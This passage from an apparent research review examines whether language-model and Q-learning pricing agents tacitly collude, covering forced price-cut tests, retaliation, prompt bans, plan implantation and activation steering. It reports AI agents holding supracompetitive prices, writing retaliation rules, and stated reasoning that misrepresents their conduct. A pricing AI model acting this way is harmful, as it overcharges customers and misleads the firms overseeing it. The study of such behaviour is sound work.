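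Sellers may keep prices high to avoid retaliation, or prices may start high and stop falling too early. In all of Lee's runs, Gemini sellers opened at $3.00 and Claude sellers at $2.50, both above the monopoly price. The sellers adjusted their prices actively for about 30 periods, after which the Gemini and Claude sellers almost stopped changing theirs. Two sellers who came down from $2.50 and stopped at $1.90 would have the same average price over the last 50 periods as two who held $1.90 by threatening each other.

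Prices can stay high even when sellers cannot reason about their rivals. Bichler and colleagues also tested UCB, a standard learning method that favours options that have paid well or that it has rarely tried. A UCB seller learns only from its own profits, yet pairs of UCB sellers were still at 0.93 on the price index after ten million periods. But most of the other simple programs in the same market ended up near the competitive price.

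The failures are more informative than the successes about whether sellers share a group objective. Sellers who aimed to raise their joint profit would have no reason to stay at $3.00, where all of them earn less than under competition. The sellers in the GPT-5 nano markets and the four frozen Gemini runs therefore probably did not have this aim, unless they were very bad at pursuing it. The near-monopoly profits of GPT-4 with P1 and of Claude Haiku 4.5 are compatible with a shared aim, but equally compatible with each seller pursuing its own profit and expecting a price cut to start a price war.

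## Testing what holds the prices up

In a simulation, an experimenter can easily test whether a price cut would start a price war by taking control of one seller, forcing it to undercut, and watching how the other responds. If the rival retaliates hard enough to make the cut unprofitable, both sellers have a good reason to keep their prices high. If it hardly reacts, the sellers may never have learned that undercutting is profitable. Customers are equally badly off in both cases, but the remedies differ, because better training would fix a failure to learn but might make retaliation more effective.

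### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 pairs of trained Q-learning programs. They forced one program to charge the price that would earn it the most in a single period, then let both programs go back to the rules they had learned. The price war that followed usually ended after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered that program's overall profit.

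When both programs had settled at $1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the other dropped to about $1.54 in the next period, whether the forced cut was small or large. This retaliation was fairly mild, since $1.54 is above the competitive price of $1.47, but it cost the undercutter 3% to 4% of its discounted profits on average.

After a small forced price cut, both programs charged even less than the forced price before they recovered. This makes it hard to dismiss the price war as a drift back to the resting point, since prices that were only drifting back would have risen without first falling further.

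Some learning programs behave differently. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), the punishment lasts only one period. The two programs then match each other's low price and raise it together in small steps back to the original level. In *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the rival visibly reacted to being undercut in only 2 of 50 experiments. In the other 48, it kept its price unchanged, even though undercutting in turn would have protected its profit.

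### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call high prices genuine collusion when sellers avoid undercutting each other because they expect retaliation, and spurious collusion when sellers are missing a chance to earn more. They produced both kinds with Q-learning programs by changing how the programs explored. Their market resembled the bakeries': each unit cost $1, the cheaper seller took every customer, and nobody would pay more than $2. At first they gave the programs no memory of past prices, so neither could retaliate.

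In one version, the programs began by choosing prices at random and explored less as time went on. They almost always settled at about $1.07, the lowest available price above cost. In the other, the programs never chose at random, but all their scores started far too high. Whenever a program tried a price, the profit fell short of the score, so the program lowered that score and moved on to another price. This went on until the scores matched the profits, by which time the programs were charging well above cost. The same thing happened when the programs had a memory but put almost no weight on the future. None of these high-priced programs punished a forced price cut, although patient programs that had a memory and had explored at random did.

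A standard Q-learning program can get stuck at high prices because it updates only the score of the price it has just charged. A low price gets a poor score if the program tries it while its rival's price is also low, and the program may not try it again after the rival's price has risen. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists three conditions that earlier research has linked to spurious collusion: little exploration, updating one score at a time, and programs often choosing the same price at the same moment. If a program always charges the same price as its rival, it gets no data on what it could earn by undercutting alone. Two sellers running the same language model might also have this problem if they tend to try the same prices at the same time.

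Researchers disagree about how much of the evidence is spurious. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied learning programs that operate batteries and argued that seeming collusion could come from imperfect exploration rather than too much sophistication. A regulator might then be able to fix it by intervening while the programs learn. In their original paper, Calvano and colleagues called a similar failure in hotel and airline pricing software "collusion by mistake." Software that ignores competitors when estimating demand underestimates how sensitive customers are to price, and so charges too much. They expected firms to drop programs that made mistakes this large. But a firm may not notice a mistake that keeps its profits high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes conditions under which Q-learning firms lock in high prices that are spurious in this sense.

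The case that Calvano and colleagues' own programs genuinely colluded is good, because prices fell close to the competitive level whenever retaliation was impossible or pointless. But Epivent and Lambin noticed that these programs also start price wars when a rival *raises* its price, which weakens the case because a seller protecting a high price has little reason to do that. In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues replied that this is still genuine collusion, since a strategy of permanent price war after any departure from the collusive price would do the same, but admitted they were puzzled that programs would learn this by trial and error.

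### High prices without threats

Failing to punish price cuts is not necessarily a mistake. The seller described earlier, which draws its prices from fixed probabilities, is one example. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) explains why such a seller can keep prices high. In the paper's model, the first seller uses a no-regret program, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have. The second seller then chooses its strategy, knowing that the first uses this program.

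Suppose the product costs nothing to make, nobody will pay more than $1, and the cheaper seller gets the one customer who comes each day. Let the second seller charge $1 on about 37% of days and something between 37 cents and $1 on the rest. It can choose the probabilities so that the first seller earns an average of 37 cents a day at any price from 37 cents to just under $1, because a lower price wins the customer just often enough to make up for the smaller margin. A tiny adjustment to the probabilities then makes the highest of these prices the most profitable, and the first seller's program learns to charge it. The second seller gets the customer on the other 63% of days and also averages about 37 cents a day. The customer therefore pays about 74 cents on average, although competition would have brought the price down to almost nothing.

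Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices must reach some fraction of the monopoly level under these conditions, and their numerical results suggest that the fraction is at least this 74%. The second seller only has to earn as much as it would by pricing at random. If the first seller uses a somewhat stricter kind of no-regret program, there is also a pair of strategies from which neither seller would gain by switching. The forced price cut wouldn't reveal any of this, because the second seller never reacts to anything. The result depends on the first seller using a particular type of learning program, so it doesn't carry over directly to language models. But it does show that high prices without punishment aren't necessarily a mistake.

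### Forced cuts among language models

Language models are harder to test because their answers vary at random, so a rival might lower its price after a forced cut for reasons unrelated to the cut. Tran and Yu (2026) dealt with this in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by copying a running market, including each agent's notes and the random numbers behind its next answers. In the copy, they forced one seller to cut its price by 10% for one period. Any later difference between the copy and the original must come from the cut, apart from some noise in the model services.

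They also calculated that a seller maximising only its current profit would cut its price by roughly 29 to 44 cents for each dollar a rival cuts. Only a larger response counts as punishment. Q-learning programs cut their prices by $1.30 per dollar, and a small language model explicitly ordered to punish cut its price by $1.72, so the test does detect punishment where it exists.

Tran and Yu tested nine language models as pricing agents without any such orders, and only GPT-5.2 punished. It lowered its price by $1.01 for each dollar of the forced cut, whereas a seller maximising current profit would have lowered it by 37 cents. When the instructions told GPT-5.2 to ignore future profit, it lowered its price by 45 cents per dollar.

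In two of the eight GPT-5.2 runs, the sellers settled at stable prices of $1.81 and $1.87, which looks like textbook tacit collusion. If a seller at $1.81 cuts its price to $1.63, it earns an extra $3.93 in that period under the demand formula. If it returns to $1.81 in the next period but the rival matches the earlier cut, it earns $9.88 less than usual, so a single period of matching is enough to make the cut unprofitable.

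The results of the other six runs were much less clear. In one, both sellers settled at $2.56, where each earned 39% *less* than under competition. One of the sellers had written a rule to defend this price by matching any rival price below $2.55 and returning to $2.56 once the rival had been back up for two rounds. So a seller can threaten retaliation to defend a price that hurts both sellers. Across all eight runs, profits averaged 14% above the competitive level, too small a difference to rule out chance. GPT-5.2 clearly tends to match price cuts, but this led to collusive profits only some of the time.

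Tran and Yu also showed that sellers can charge the same prices and earn the same profits while using different strategies. They trained a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that copied its last price, and it learned to keep its price high. When they trained the model against a rival that frequently undercut it, it often learned to match the cuts. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both kinds of pair charged about $2.00 and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. In the first kind, neither seller reacted when the researchers forced the other to cut its price, so undercutting was profitable. In the second kind, the rival matched the cut in full, which made the cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

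### Reading a strategy from the price record

Fish and colleagues did not force price cuts on their GPT-4 agents. They looked for punishment in the prices that the agents had charged anyway, by fitting the equation

price now = constant + a × own last price + b × rival's last price.

The coefficient a measures how sticky a seller's price is, and b how much the seller follows its rival. Both estimates come from periods 101 to 300 of the main experiment, with a separate constant for each seller in each run. Standard errors are in brackets.

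| | Instructions P1 | Instructions P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own last price (a) | 0.484 (0.102) | 0.280 (0.083) |
| Rival's last price (b) | 0.103 (0.046) | 0.022 (0.013) |
| Share of price variation explained | 21% | 8% |

Under P1, the instructions that led to higher prices, a ten-cent price cut by the rival is followed by a cut of about one cent in the next period. Under P2, the cut that follows is about a fifth of a cent, which is hard to distinguish from no response. Fish and colleagues read these figures as consistent with a reward-punishment strategy that responds more strongly under P1. That difference fits their other results, but it could plausibly be chance, since it is 0.081 cents per one-cent cut by the rival, with a standard error of about 0.048.

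Even the P1 response is too weak to deter undercutting. Suppose both sellers charge $1.92 and one drops to $1.66 for a single period, which earns it an extra $7.42. If the rival reacts as the P1 figures predict, it lowers its price by less than three cents. That costs the undercutter $1.35 in the next period and about $2.60 in total as the response fades. The agents might react more strongly to a large cut than to the small daily movements that probably make up most of the data, but showing that would require evidence other than this regression.

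A positive b doesn't necessarily indicate punishment either. A seller that only maximised its current profit, taking its rival's last price as given, could have a b as high as 0.43. Tran and Yu calculated b for four sellers on which they had also forced price cuts, all of which had a version of P1. The gpt-oss models in the table are open-weights models from OpenAI.

| Seller | Coefficient on rival's last price | Response per dollar of forced cut | Response if maximising current profit |
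|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | $1.01 | $0.37 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.28 | $0.42 | $0.40 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.07 | $0.23 | $0.41 |
| gpt-oss-20b, told to ignore future profit | 0.21 | $0.21 | $0.40 |

The largest coefficient belongs to gpt-oss-120b, which did not punish. The version of gpt-oss-20b that had no reason to punish has a coefficient twice as large as GPT-4's under P1. The regression could also miss real punishment. If two sellers never changed their prices, it could not measure how strongly they would react to a cut.

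### What the agents write

The threat of retaliation can keep prices high even if no seller retaliates. Bichler and colleagues point out that a language-model agent may pass up a profitable price cut because it expects its rival to charge less afterwards. If both sellers do this, the price record will contain no retaliation, but the agents' notes might still mention it.

Fish and colleagues split the plans from their main experiment into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that contained "price war" or "pricing war". Some of these might have come from agents that wanted to start a price war, so the researchers used a language tool to represent each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers and checked whether it was closer to statements about avoiding a price war or about starting one. By this measure, 221 of the 239 were about avoiding one. After adjusting for the number of sentences written under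 each set of instructions, such sentences were about 1.6 times as common with P1 as with P2.

Mentions of a price war were still very rare, at only one sentence in 370. Since the runs produced 25,200 plans, at most about 1% of plans contain such a sentence. The search misses sentences that express the same worry in other words, so Fish and colleagues also sorted all the sentences into 20 groups by meaning. P2 agents wrote relatively more about undercutting and exploring, while P1 agents wrote relatively more about keeping prices in a profitable range and reacting to the competitor. This matches the difference in their prices, but it doesn't show that the writing affects the prices.

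Agents can also write about retaliation without retaliating. In Tran and Yu's experiments, some open-weights models mentioned a price war or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but did not punish a forced price cut. GPT-5.2 mentioned one or the other in 46% of its responses, and it did match cuts. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) found across nine models that stated reasoning is an unreliable guide to collusive conduct.

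### Implanting a plan

Fish and colleagues used a method they call implantation to test whether an agent's written plans and insights affect its prices. They reset a run to just before a particular period, replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence, erased its insights, and let it set one price. They then compared this price with the one the agent had charged in that period of the original run.

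Fish and colleagues took three sentences about avoiding price wars from plans that P1 agents had written. They implanted each sentence in both agents of all 42 runs, at every period from 2 to 13, which gave 3,024 observations. Prices rose by 3.9 cents on average. Four sentences that recommended undercutting gave 4,032 observations, and prices fell by 3.8 cents. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). Fish and colleagues describe each effect as about 5% of the monopoly markup, but the markup is 92 cents, so each is closer to 4%.

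The monopoly price is 45 cents above the competitive price. Even the P2 sellers ended up 22 cents above the competitive price, and one sentence about price wars accounts for less than a fifth of that gap. But the experiment measured only one price after one sentence. If an agent copied the same plan forward for a hundred periods, its price might rise much further, because each slightly higher price would enter the history that both sellers read. The effect might also fade as the agent gathered evidence about what sells. The implants came in the first 13 periods, when agents were still searching for a good price, so the experiment doesn't show how much such a plan matters by the end of a run.

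The bigger problem is that the researchers changed two things at once. Agents that received an implanted sentence also lost everything else in their notes, which could have moved their prices by itself. But losing the notes can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions, so the 7.7-cent difference between them is good evidence that the content of the plan matters. We don't know how much of that difference came from each kind of sentence. If losing the notes raised prices by three cents, for example, the warning about price wars would have added only about one cent, and the advice to undercut would have taken away nearly seven. Implanting a neutral sentence in the same way would have shown the effect of losing the notes alone.

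The same uncertainty affects the comparison between P1 and P2. The price-war sentences raised prices by 5.8 cents in P2 runs but only 2.0 cents in P1 runs, while the undercutting sentences lowered them by 2.5 cents in P2 runs and 5.0 cents in P1 runs. Fish and colleagues conclude that the price-war sentences had less effect on P1 agents because those agents were already inclined to avoid price wars. That may well be right, but P2 agents had written more about undercutting, and erasing those notes would probably have raised their prices whatever the researchers put in their place.

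Tran and Yu also did the reverse of implantation, keeping the notes and changing the goal. They rebuilt the GPT-5.2 run that had settled at $1.81, with the same prices, history and notes, but told the agents that only current profit counted. The plans still contained the rule to match a rival's cut, but the agents now lowered their prices by only 40 cents for each dollar of a forced cut, which is about what maximising current profit would require. With the original goal, they had matched the cut in full. The comparison rests on four forced cuts in a single run, but it suggests that a written plan to retaliate affects GPT-5.2's prices only when retaliation also serves the goal in its instructions, which in these experiments was always its own firm's profit.

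## Changing the instructions

In nearly all the runs described so far, the agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit. Researchers have since varied those instructions, for example by telling the agents to care less about the future or by forbidding them to collude. Prices often changed a great deal, as they had between P1 and P2. Any useful pricing agent responds to its instructions, so this sensitivity does not by itself show that the high prices are an artifact of the prompt. We need to look at which changes bring prices down to the competitive level, and why.

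### Telling agents to care less about the future

Retaliation only deters sellers that care about their later profit, so impatient sellers should find it harder to keep prices high. Economists have observed this in experiments with human subjects.

Fish and colleagues tested a variant of P2 on GPT-4. They replaced the line that made long-run profit the top priority with a request for profit over many periods, and added that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". In 12 runs, the average price was $1.685, compared with $1.689 under P2, and the average profit was $28.25, compared with $28.62. The agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention a price war as the plans under P2, and 91 of the 94 sentences on the subject were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it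 down, made the model dwell on it.

Keppo and colleagues instead gave their agents an explicit discount factor. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a mid-sized open-weights model whose reasoning skills were distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. In each period, the agent received its cost, its discount factor, up to 100 periods of market history and the pricing strategy it wrote in the previous period. Each condition had 10 runs. A run ended when the two prices met the 5% rule described earlier, or at period 1,000 if they never did.

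With a discount factor of 0.95, all ten pairs settled, after 195 periods on average. Their average price was $1.80, 22% above the competitive price. With a discount factor of 0, the average was $1.47, almost exactly the competitive price. Individual runs differed from these averages by only a few cents.

The two studies seem to disagree, but both results can be right. "Sooner is preferred" describes a seller with a discount factor of 0.99 as well as one with a discount factor of 0.1. Suppose two sellers both charge $1.69, where each makes $30.14. If one of them cuts its price to about $1.57, the most profitable cut, it makes $31.71 for one period. If its rival then charges the competitive price for good, the cut pays only when the discount factor is below

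(31.71 − 30.14) / (31.71 − 22.29) ≈ 0.17.

At $1.69, a seller gains from undercutting only if its discount factor is below 0.17, meaning that it values next period's dollar at less than 17 cents. At the monopoly price, the threshold was 0.39. Keppo and colleagues proved, for a simpler demand formula, that the threshold always rises with the price the sellers are trying to hold. A mild preference for early profit therefore gives GPT-4 sellers at $1.69 no reason to cut their prices. A discount factor of 0 is a much more drastic change, because threats of later punishment can't deter a seller that places no value on future profit.

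The models differ too, and a reasoning model may make better use of a number than GPT-4 makes of a vague phrase. Keppo and colleagues' matched pairs cover only the two extremes of the discount factor. A test in the middle would be more informative than either study. At a discount factor of 0.5, permanent retaliation could still support the monopoly price. Agents that weigh future losses as the theory assumes could keep their prices high, while agents that only react to how impatient the instructions sound would probably charge less.

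They repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, a closed OpenAI model, using five runs per condition. The patient pairs charged $2.31 and the impatient ones about $1.05. GPT-5-mini clearly reacted to the instruction, seemingly much more strongly than DeepSeek, but it overshot in both directions, and neither price makes sense for the sellers. Two sellers who both charge $2.31 make about $23.90 each, barely more than the $22.29 they would make by competing. The DeepSeek pairs at $1.80 made about $32.70.

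### Telling agents not to collude

An obvious remedy is to forbid collusion in the prompt. The table shows the results of doing this with three models. The profit indices for GPT-5-mini are calculated from its average prices.

| Sellers | Price without the ban | Price with the ban | Profit index without the ban | Profit index with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, patient | $2.31 | $1.04 | 0.14 | −1.76 |
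| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | $1.67 | $1.90 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.55 | $1.47 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The GPT-5-mini figures come from Keppo and colleagues, who told the agents to avoid collusion without specifying how. They call the instruction remarkably effective, and customers would benefit from the low prices, but the agents aren't pricing competitively. At $1.04 each seller makes about $2.20, and either could more than triple that by raising its own price to $1.33 while its rival stayed at $1.04. A competing seller would raise its price. A firm would also drop this instruction quickly, since it costs the firm 90% of the profit it would earn under ordinary competition.

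The ban may not have caused the fall, at least not through any understanding of collusion. Impatient GPT-5-mini pairs ended up at nearly the same price without a ban, so the model may simply race to undercut whenever its instructions point away from cooperation. A result from Keppo and colleagues supports this reading. When they combined the ban with a market in which one seller could not see the other's prices, which makes undercutting harder, the average price was $1.44, close to the competitive level.

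The other two rows come from *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper arguing that pricing agents should have to pass a behavioural test before firms can use them. The main experiments used a small, 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with 20 runs per prompt and 300 periods per run. The agents kept no notes, and their market history began with one invented period in which both prices were within five cents of the competitive price. The ban was an instruction to "avoid both intentional and tacit collusion with competitors".

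With the ban, the small model charged 23 cents more and earned less. The paper calls this the worst of both worlds, since customers and firms both lose. If both sellers had held a steady $1.90, each would have made about $33.70, but they averaged $24.44, so their prices must have been unstable or far apart. They were not competing either, since a competitive seller whose rival charged $1.90 would have cut its price, and could have made about $40 by charging $1.65. The rise in price is barely statistically significant. The fall in the profit index is not significant, because the 95% confidence interval for the banned pairs runs from about −0.10 to 0.47.

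This model had trouble following any instructions. Pairs explicitly told to collude charged $1.78, less than pairs told not to. Pairs told to maximise demand charged $1.84, although selling more requires charging less. In a version without competition, the model made $48.70 per period when its goal was profit and $59.77 when its goal was demand. It would probably have failed the competence check that Fish and colleagues used to select GPT-4. The position paper's explanation is that the extra text in the prompt made the agents less rational. Adding a description of how cartels work raised the price further, to $2.07, which fits that explanation.

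Under the ban, the average price set by GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, was within a tenth of a cent of the competitive price. Adding the cartel description or a warning about penalties made no difference. This is the best evidence so far that an instruction can produce competitive prices. But the invented first period started the sellers at about $1.47, so agents that responded to the ban by leaving their prices alone would have had the same average. Starting the sellers at $1.90 would show whether the ban makes them compete or only stops them from raising prices.

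Milder wording had less effect. In the position paper, when the small model was told that the government was monitoring its behaviour, the profit index fell from 0.44 to 0.28, a drop well within the range of chance. When it was told that the government was monitoring its thoughts, the index did not change. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found that a warning in the prompt of another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, reduced above-competitive pricing but did not eliminate it.

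Garra also tested a version of the simulation that deducted expected legal damages from the sellers' earnings. These damages grew with the overcharge. Prices under P1 fell close to the competitive level, and the gap between P1 and P2 was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that the wording of the instructions matters less when high prices are no longer profitable.

Keppo and colleagues also point out practical problems with a ban. Firms may have little reason to include one, and authorities may be unable to check whether they did. Merchants also can't rely on asking the model whether it will collude. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 in ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude, it said it would not. A merchant acting in good faith could get this reassurance and still end up with a supracompetitive price.

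### Letting a model write the instructions

Researchers wrote all of these prompts by hand. Firms increasingly let software improve their prompts by trial and error, which might produce wording no manager would think of. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) tested this with two sellers in a market like Fish and colleagues', except that customers' sensitivity to price drifted over time.

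The sellers began with a basic prompt and no strategic advice. After they traded in several markets, another language model, the optimiser, read the complete records, including both sellers' notes, and wrote a page of general advice. Both sellers received the same advice for the next round, and the optimiser then revised it. Tian told the optimiser not to give specific prices or use the advice to pass secret messages.

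Prices were above the competitive level from the start. Three rounds of optimisation did not significantly change the sellers' total profit, but they made prices steadier and divided the profit more evenly. By the third round, each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level than at the beginning (p = 0.03). This is modest evidence, because Tian compared several rounds on two measures and one such difference could easily arise by chance. The sellers behaved similarly in markets that were not used in the optimisation. The advice included keeping a stable discount relative to the rival and avoiding identical prices.

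Tian's experiment comes closer to a group objective than the others because both sellers use the same advice. A tactic that helps one seller at the other's expense does not improve the advice's overall record, which pushes the optimiser towards advice that benefits the pair, even if neither seller cares about the other. The joint aim, if there is one, belongs to the optimisation procedure. A competition authority might well compare this to two rivals hiring the same consultant and showing the consultant all their books. Giving each seller its own optimiser, with access to only that seller's records, would show whether steady high prices emerge without a shared one.

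### Removing the business vocabulary and changing the language

Another possibility is that words such as "price" and "competitor" remind the model of business texts that describe price wars as a bad idea. The position paper removed these words and presented the market as a problem about symbols. The agent had to choose X to maximize Y, where Y = XZ − WZ and X could not exceed 2.89. Here X is the price, Y the profit, Z the quantity sold and W the cost per unit.

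The small DeepSeek model chose an average X of 2.83. At such prices the sellers made only about $7 per period, a third of the competitive profit. They had probably pushed X towards its limit because the formula gives a better result for a larger X if Z stays fixed. When the researchers explained how the sellers' choices affected each other, the average fell to about 2.40, still far above the monopoly price. So the high prices do not depend on business vocabulary, but without it this model hardly seems to be playing the pricing game.

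Translating the instructions is a gentler test because it changes the words but not the request. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026), who work at Brazil's competition authority, ran a two-seller market in English and Portuguese, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model specialised in Portuguese. Each unit cost 2, and a seller charging p against a rival charging r sold 1,400 − 200p + 100r units. This gives a competitive price of 6 and a monopoly price of 8.

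Prices stabilised above the competitive level even when the agents could not communicate. The agents also had less to gain from colluding than those in Fish and colleagues' logit market. Each seller makes 3,200 at the competitive price and 3,600 at the monopoly price, a gain of 12.5%, compared with 51% in the logit market. The language of the prompt influenced the outcome too, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the agents simply work out the best strategy for the goal they have been given, because that strategy is the same when the prompt is in Portuguese.

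### Does sensitivity to wording make the result an artifact?

Seemingly harmless changes in wording can clearly change prices, but the high prices aren't necessarily an artifact of the wording. A price can fall from $1.90 to $1.69 and still be well above the competitive price of $1.47. GPT-4 sellers charged supracompetitive prices under P1, P2 and the impatient variant of P2.

With at least one model, a prompt can largely eliminate supracompetitive pricing without banning collusion or telling the agents to ignore the future. When Garra repeated Fish and colleagues' main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs per prompt, 76% of the P1 runs ended above the competitive price, compared with only 29% of the P2 runs, whose average price was below it. P2 is a reasonable alternative to P1 that asks for long-run profit and contains no ban on collusion.

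Neither prompt is neutral, though. P2 includes a reminder that a lower price sells more, and P1 includes a warning against undermining profitability. The natural baseline would be the opening that P1 and P2 share, but Fish and colleagues did not report any two-seller runs with that opening alone. The default prompt in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* is almost the same as that opening, and it gave profit indices of 0.44 with the small DeepSeek model and 0.20 with GPT-5.4. Tian's sellers also charged supracompetitive prices before receiving any advice. A plain request for profit is therefore enough to produce supracompetitive prices in several models, though the effect in GPT-5.4 is fairly small.

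A better defence of the experiments is that firms would normally ask for "maximise long-run profit". If high prices depend on that phrase, the experiment has reproduced the situation it was meant to study. An instruction to ignore all future profit would be odd for a firm that plans to stay in business. This defence is convincing for the general finding, but it doesn't extend to the exact price in any one study. Real prompts will be longer than P1 and will mention other things, such as stock levels and brand image, and nobody knows whether those additions would raise or lower prices.

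There is also evidence that the tendency to price high depends on the model's internal activity as well as the prompt. The position paper describes an experiment that kept the default prompt but changed the small DeepSeek model's internal activity while it was generating text. The researchers had found a direction in that activity that separated reasoning followed by higher profits from reasoning followed by lower ones. Pushing the model one way along this direction lowered the profit index to 0.01, and pushing it the other way raised it to 0.78. Another language model read the agents' reasoning and rated it about equally likely to be collusive in both cases.

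However, sensitivity to instructions is evidence against a group objective. Sellers with a shared aim of keeping prices high would have a reason to keep them high even when each was told that only today's profit mattered. The DeepSeek pairs in Keppo and colleagues' experiment charged 22% more than the competitive price when their instructions gave weight to future profit, and dropped to the competitive price when the instructions did not. We would expect this if each agent was trying to earn what its own firm had asked for.

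## Changing the sellers and the market

Most of the results so far come from simulations in which copies of one model, given the same instructions, sell equally good products and demand never changes. In real markets, sellers and their products differ, and demand changes. If prices stay high when simulations include these differences, the high prices are less likely to be an artifact of the simplified design. If prices fall, how they fall may show what had kept them high.

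### Noise, unequal products and different prompts

Fish and colleagues first made demand random. In each period, the value of buying nothing was −5 cents, 0 or 5 cents, and the prompt included the warning that "the same price might earn different profits on different days". Two sellers charging the monopoly price would then each sell about 34 to 38 units, instead of a steady 36.5. In 21 runs per prompt, the GPT-4 sellers still charged prices above the competitive level, and sellers given prompt P1 still charged more than those given P2 (p < 0.001).

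In theory, noise undermines collusion when a seller can't tell a random drop in sales from one caused by a rival's secret price cut. Here the agents could read the rival's exact price in the market history, so no price cut was secret and the test was a mild one.

The next change raised the quality of one seller's product, making it worth $2.75 to customers while the other's stayed at $2. The demand formula then gives competitive prices of about $1.86 and $1.34, and profits of about $60.50 and $9.40. In 12 runs per prompt, both sellers charged and earned more than these competitive levels, and the seller of the better product charged more than its rival. So the high prices don't depend on two identical sellers choosing the same price.

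The unequal market also provides weak evidence that the sellers were not trying to maximize their combined profit. A single owner of both firms would charge about $2.38 for each product and sell very little of the weaker one, which would leave the weaker firm with about $5.40, less than it makes under competition. Two sellers that wanted the largest possible total would have moved in this direction, but the weaker seller earned more than its competitive profit. The evidence is only weak because neither agent could see the other's profits or knew that the products differed, so they could hardly have found the single owner's solution.

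Finally, Fish and colleagues gave P1 to one seller and P2 to the other. Both still charged supracompetitive prices and earned supracompetitive profits. The P2 seller charged less than the P1 seller (p < 0.05) and earned more (p < 0.0001), since its price was closer to the one that would maximise its current profit. A firm using P1 would not necessarily gain by switching to P2, because P1 sellers charged less against a P2 seller than against another P1 seller.

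### Differences in patience, data and software

Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers more systematically and ran each combination ten times. The table shows their results for the DeepSeek model, including the patient pairs described earlier. All percentages are relative to the two-seller competitive price of $1.47.

| Sellers | Price | Above $1.47 | Periods until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
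| Two patient sellers | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one caring only about current profit | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One seeing the rival's prices, one not | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| One language model, one fixed Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% | never |
| One language model, one Q-learning program still learning | $1.58 | 8% | never |
| One 32-billion and one 14-billion-parameter model | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
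| Three patient sellers | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient sellers | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient sellers | $1.51 | 3% | never |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ. Pairing a patient seller with a short-sighted one is a good test of what kind of collusion this is. Taken literally, their theory predicts a competitive price for this pair, because threats don't deter the short-sighted seller, but the actual price was 10% above the competitive one.

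A patient seller may have a reason to charge more even without collusion. Suppose the short-sighted seller always picks the price that earns it the most against its rival's last price. The demand formula implies that the patient seller then earns the most by holding its price at about $1.64. The short-sighted seller responds by charging about $1.54, and the patient one makes $23.70, compared with $22.29 under competition. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller held $1.65 and the short-sighted one charged $1.60. Most of the 10% could therefore come from one seller raising its price in its own interest and the other following, without either threatening the other.

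Something similar may explain the pairs with unequal data. In the example run for these pairs, the seller that could not see its rival's prices cautiously chose $1.60 in the second period and stayed there. The other seller tried higher prices, noticed that its rival did not follow, and settled at $1.55.

The theory offers a different reason why unequal data should weaken collusion. A price cut that the rival doesn't notice goes unpunished. If the rival notices with probability ρ and then charges the competitive price for good, holding the monopoly price is worthwhile only when

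δ ≥ 7.42 / (7.42 + 11.46ρ),

where $7.42 is the one-period gain from undercutting and $11.46 the later loss in each period. With ρ = 1, this gives the familiar 0.39. If the rival notices only one cut in four, the threshold rises to 0.72. But a seller in this market doesn't need to see its rival's price to notice a large cut. If the rival dropped from $1.92 to $1.66, the seller's own sales would fall from 36.5 units to 21.7 overnight, and nothing else in the simulation could cause that. The agent without data probably didn't draw this inference, or never had a high enough price to defend.

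The pairs of a language model and a Q-learning program never settled within 1,000 periods. Keppo and colleagues suggest that a Q-learning program can't interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation. In one run, the language model wrote that it was keeping its price at $1.59 to "foster cooperation", and later cut it to $1.51 because its rival had cut its price. But this problem may not be specific to language models. Keppo and colleagues had trained each Q-learning program against another Q-learning program, and Calvano and colleagues found that their trained programs largely stopped colluding when they met new partners of the same kind. The percentages are rough, because for runs that never settled they are based only on the lowest price in the final period.

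Model size made little difference to the final price, though the sellers took more than twice as long to reach it. In one run, the larger model wrote about avoiding price wars 97 times in the first 344 periods and held a fairly steady price, and the smaller one gradually followed. The larger model then moved to about $1.75 while the smaller stayed near $1.80. At those prices, the larger model makes about $34.30 per period and the smaller $30. DeepSeek produced both models by distilling the same large model, so this pair is weak evidence about sellers whose models have different origins.

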